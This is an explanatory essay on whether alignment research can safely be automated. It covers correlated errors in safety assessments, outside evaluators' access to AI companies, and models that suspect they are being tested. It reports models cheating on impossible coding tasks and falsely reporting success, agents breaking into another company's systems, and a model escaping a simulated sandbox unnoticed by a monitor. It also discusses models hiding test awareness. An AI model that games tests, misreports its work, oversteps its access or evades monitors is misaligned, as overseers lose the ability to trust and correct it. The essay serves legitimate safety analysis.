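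Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute set out the plan step by step, in order to criticise it, in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). In this plan, people first build Agent 0 and satisfy themselves that it isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Agent 0 and its human colleagues then research how to align Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses Agent 2. People do less of the research each time. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can always do the research needed to align it.

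Small risks add up over such a chain. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of letting a scheming agent through, the chance that at least one gets through in ten steps is almost 10 per cent. Later assessments would then depend on research by an agent that might sabotage it.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with agents that are not scheming but still help to produce a safety assessment that is convincing and wrong. They set aside sabotage, as well as the possibility that researchers fail to align the next agent and know it. This seems a fair simplification for current models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case.

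### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

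A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Few people could write a rule for recognising buses in photographs, but almost everyone can recognise them, so developers can train a model on people's answers. Supervision is harder when human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all tend to make the same mistake, and a model trained on their approval will learn to make it too.

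Alignment research involves many tasks of this kind because researchers cannot directly observe what they want to know. To make a model better at coding, they can adjust its training and measure the result on a benchmark. But they cannot give a model a real chance to do serious harm just to see whether it would, so they study proxies. They test the model's honesty, try to provoke it into misbehaving, examine its internal states, or experiment on weaker models that they have deliberately made misaligned. A bank manager could similarly test a clerk by leaving a £20 note on the floor. A clerk who hands in the note might still steal a million pounds if he were sure nobody would find out, so the manager has to judge how well the test predicts what he would do then.

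Even tasks that look well defined require judgement. An agent that tries to provoke bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret an ambiguous reply and which results to report. People still choose the targets and put the evidence together. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to invent the measures as well, including ones like the "performance gap recovered". An unnoticed flaw in an agent's measure would affect every study aimed at improving the score.

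### Why AI-generated errors may be harder to catch

People also make mistakes in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes by AI systems may be harder to find.

Training a model on reviewers' approval creates optimisation pressure that removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model tends to make 100 kinds of error and reviewers can spot 80 of them. After training, its papers may contain only the other 20 kinds. The papers are better, but reviewers learn very little from finding nothing wrong with them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, similarly warns that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Models still cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time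 and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of attempts. Those cases were easy to catch because the testers knew the tasks were impossible.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make and that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

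The agents' work may also be more closely correlated than that of human researchers, because the agents are often copies of one model. There will also be more of it, so reviewers will have less time for each paper and more hidden connections between papers to find. Lack of time has already been a problem in one investigation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site and more material than they could read. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

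A method for aligning a superintelligence may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. Mathematicians can use a proof checker when they cannot follow a proof, but no program can check whether a test of honesty measures honesty.

These reasons are plausible, but nobody has shown that reviewers miss more errors in AI-written alignment research than in human work. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, and a strange mistake may be easier to spot than a familiar one. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty AI output without telling them, to see whether they notice the flaws, but expresses doubt that the design would work in its present form. The *BMJ* trial of planted errors shows that such experiments are possible, though, and a version with both human and AI-written papers would test the claim directly.

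### Learning from mistakes

Most sciences survive bad judgement because later results expose it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led them to abandon the idea, and the delay did little harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on later results to correct them. If an assessment is too optimistic, a company may deploy a misaligned system, and the error may come to light through a catastrophe.

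Smaller failures can help correct safety assessments. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Trial and error can therefore correct an assessment when models misbehave in ways people notice and survive, but not when a system's first visible failure is irreversible. Nobody can be sure that more capable systems will fail in small, noticeable ways first.

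### Five clean results and one shared assumption

An assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose Agent 1 has a serious fault and five studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). But if all five assume that agents behave the same way in tests as in real use, and miss the fault only when this is false, they will all miss it once in ten cases. That is 10,000 times as often, although each study is as reliable as before.

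Even a small chance that the shared assumption is false matters. Suppose that chance is 2 per cent, and unrelated mistakes account for the rest of each study's 10 per cent chance of missing the fault. All five studies will then miss it about once in 50 cases. Another five studies that made the same assumption would hardly lower that rate.

The company wants to know how likely Agent 1 is to be faulty once all five studies have found nothing. If one in five such agents is faulty and the studies never raise a false alarm, the probability is

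0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

where m is the chance that all five miss a fault.

| How the studies can fail | Chance that all five miss a fault | Chance that the agent is faulty after five clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Together in 2 per cent of cases, otherwise independently | 1 in 50 | About 1 in 200 |
| Only together | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 41 |

A company that would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 should release the agent only if the studies' errors are independent, but the five reports might look the same in all three cases.

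Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on one theory of how language models come to behave as they do. Researchers may notice that two papers use the same technique, but they can easily overlook a theory that everyone takes for granted. The connections between papers can also change suddenly, because a new agent that learned to influence its own training would invalidate every study that had assumed this was impossible. An agent could pick out a few key papers so that people had less to combine, but they would then have to trust its judgement about which papers mattered.

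Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that companies already combine evidence in this way. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The report supports this with four narrower claims. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" in two of them, which concern experience with earlier models and the company's own alignment tests, and "somewhat unlikely" in the two about training. Four weaker claims can justify a stronger conclusion if they could fail separately. But if Anthropic's tests have a blind spot, it could affect both the company's experience with earlier models and its tests of the new ones.

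The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Such a review may catch small mistakes, but it is hardly independent when the assessment covers Claude models. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out a similar problem with tests, since Anthropic and OpenAI have used their models to help debug the software that evaluates those models.

### Evaluating the work or the worker

Carlsmith offers a more hopeful view, based on a distinction between two ways of evaluating research. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it (output-focused evaluation) and can ask who wrote it, how they worked and whether their earlier books were reliable (process-focused evaluation). People usually do both. But it is harder to find out whether an AI system is trying to get things right than whether a colleague is, so people have to rely more on checking the work itself.

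Researchers can still study the process by testing an agent on problems where they know the answers, looking at its internal states, and trying to predict how it will behave where they can't check. This is close to what computational reliabilists recommend for AlphaFold, and it has the same weakness with new kinds of problem.

Carlsmith is optimistic about what he calls empirical alignment research, where people who disagree about a result can run another experiment. He compares it to biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI work in those fields, and their methods might carry over to alignment. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as developing an overall strategy or arguing about threats that nobody can yet test. People evaluate this work by thinking and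 arguing about it, and they often keep disagreeing, as they do in philosophy.

Carlsmith is hopeful mainly because automated empirical research could improve the ways of checking everything else. Thousands of capable agents could test oversight methods, develop tools for reading models' internal states, and look for signs of scheming. He concludes that there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, provided developers invest enough in it and slow down the rest of AI development if necessary.

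Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual work because someone has to combine many results into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think an undetected mistake is most likely to do harm at this step. Automating experiments would give the people who make the estimate more and better evidence, but not necessarily better judgement about how it fits together.

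### Breaking a judgement into parts

One way to improve that judgement is to divide it into smaller questions. To judge whether Agent 1 is scheming, a person might ask whether an agent ran an experiment as described, whether the data support its conclusion, and how relevant an experiment on a small model is to Agent 1. AI systems can help answer each question. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides until they reach a single point that a person can judge. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they are meant to let people supervise work they could not evaluate alone.

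Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. First, some parts remain fuzzy, and experts could disagree about the relevance of the small model as much as they did about the original question. This is tolerable if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are. Second, the answers are hard to combine. Debate works best when a conclusion follows logically from its parts, so that one false step refutes it. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities that depend on one another. A person could judge all five studies in the example above correctly and still multiply the five chances of error as if they were independent.

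Developers could instead train agents on a task that people can supervise and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict a poor measure.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, which researchers could score by how well another agent can predict the conclusions of the whole body from those few. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to miss. They also suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot. If non-experts reach the right answers with a method's help, there is some reason to expect the method to help experts with questions they cannot answer on their own.

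### When delegation is justified

A contributor to an online forum on AI safety argues that alignment researchers should ask when people are justified in delegating the evaluation of AI systems to another AI system, rather than how to verify that the evaluating system is aligned enough. The contributor distinguishes testing whether a model breaks given principles, which people can already delegate fairly safely, from specifying what counts as misalignment. Principles are general and always leave some cases open, so whoever specifies them needs discretion, as an official does when a rule does not fit a person's circumstances.

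On this argument, Koskinen is right that people who depend on an opaque process need more than evidence of its reliability, but the process need not be a moral agent. People could trust an AI system with discretion if it can predictably handle cases that the rules don't settle and remains open to correction.

This is a useful change of question because people routinely delegate to doctors and engineers without verifying everything they do. But someone still needs evidence that the system is predictable and open to correction, and most ways to get it involve testing the system's behaviour. The contributor acknowledges that a system able to recognise tests could hide the errors that people need to correct.

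### Who checks the companies

AI companies assess their own models, and outsiders have only recently gained much access to the evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

In October Anthropic went further by giving six METR staff office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessors, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. They can publish their findings without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say publicly that a required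 cut went too far, without revealing what was cut. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access, and those who do narrow reviews need its permission to publish.

OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the four assessors as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each studies a particular topic:

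| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | A broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it may talk to |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, using its safety case documents | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
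| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that nobody will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and that the agreements give less than the "employee-level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read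 the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

These arrangements give some outsiders, such as METR, grounds to judge a company's assessment and dispute it in public, but the company still decides whether to release a model. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Within days, Anthropic concluded that its new model Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that METR's estimate rules out such confidence, although the estimate concerned a different internal model with similar abilities.

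Outside readers have to rely on the evaluators. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to say where this evidence had affected its conclusions, but readers cannot weigh it themselves.

### Models that suspect a test

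There is now serious doubt that agents behave the same way in tests as in real use. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of unreleased models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs of one test. A model that considers this may not conclude that it is being tested, and may not behave differently if it does. But Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless in tests and act differently in use, and that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of being tested.

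Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 test conversations. If the conversations resemble real use, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the model misbehaves in less than about 0.3 per cent of such conversations. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of them and would always behave well when it did. Only the other 40 conversations are informative, and the evaluator can conclude with the same confidence only that the model misbehaves in less than about 7 per cent of conversations in which it does not suspect a test. The truth probably lies between these extremes, and evaluators need to know how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

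*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices. The figure was between 32 and 36 per cent for three other recent Claude models. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audits.

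More studies of the same kind would not solve the problem, because models' awareness of being tested could distort all of them together. Evaluators need evidence that could fail in a different way, such as records of what models do in real use or readings of their internal states. Monitoring models in use is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

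One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning, which people can read for signs of deception or suspicion. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. The institute also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The institute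 concludes that monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

At the evaluation stage, people could overturn a single study by repeating it or checking its data. At the inference stage, they could reject an overall assessment whose evidence rests on one doubtful assumption. Only the company and the few outsiders it gives access can see enough to do either reliably, and neither group has a sure way to detect an error that all the studies share.
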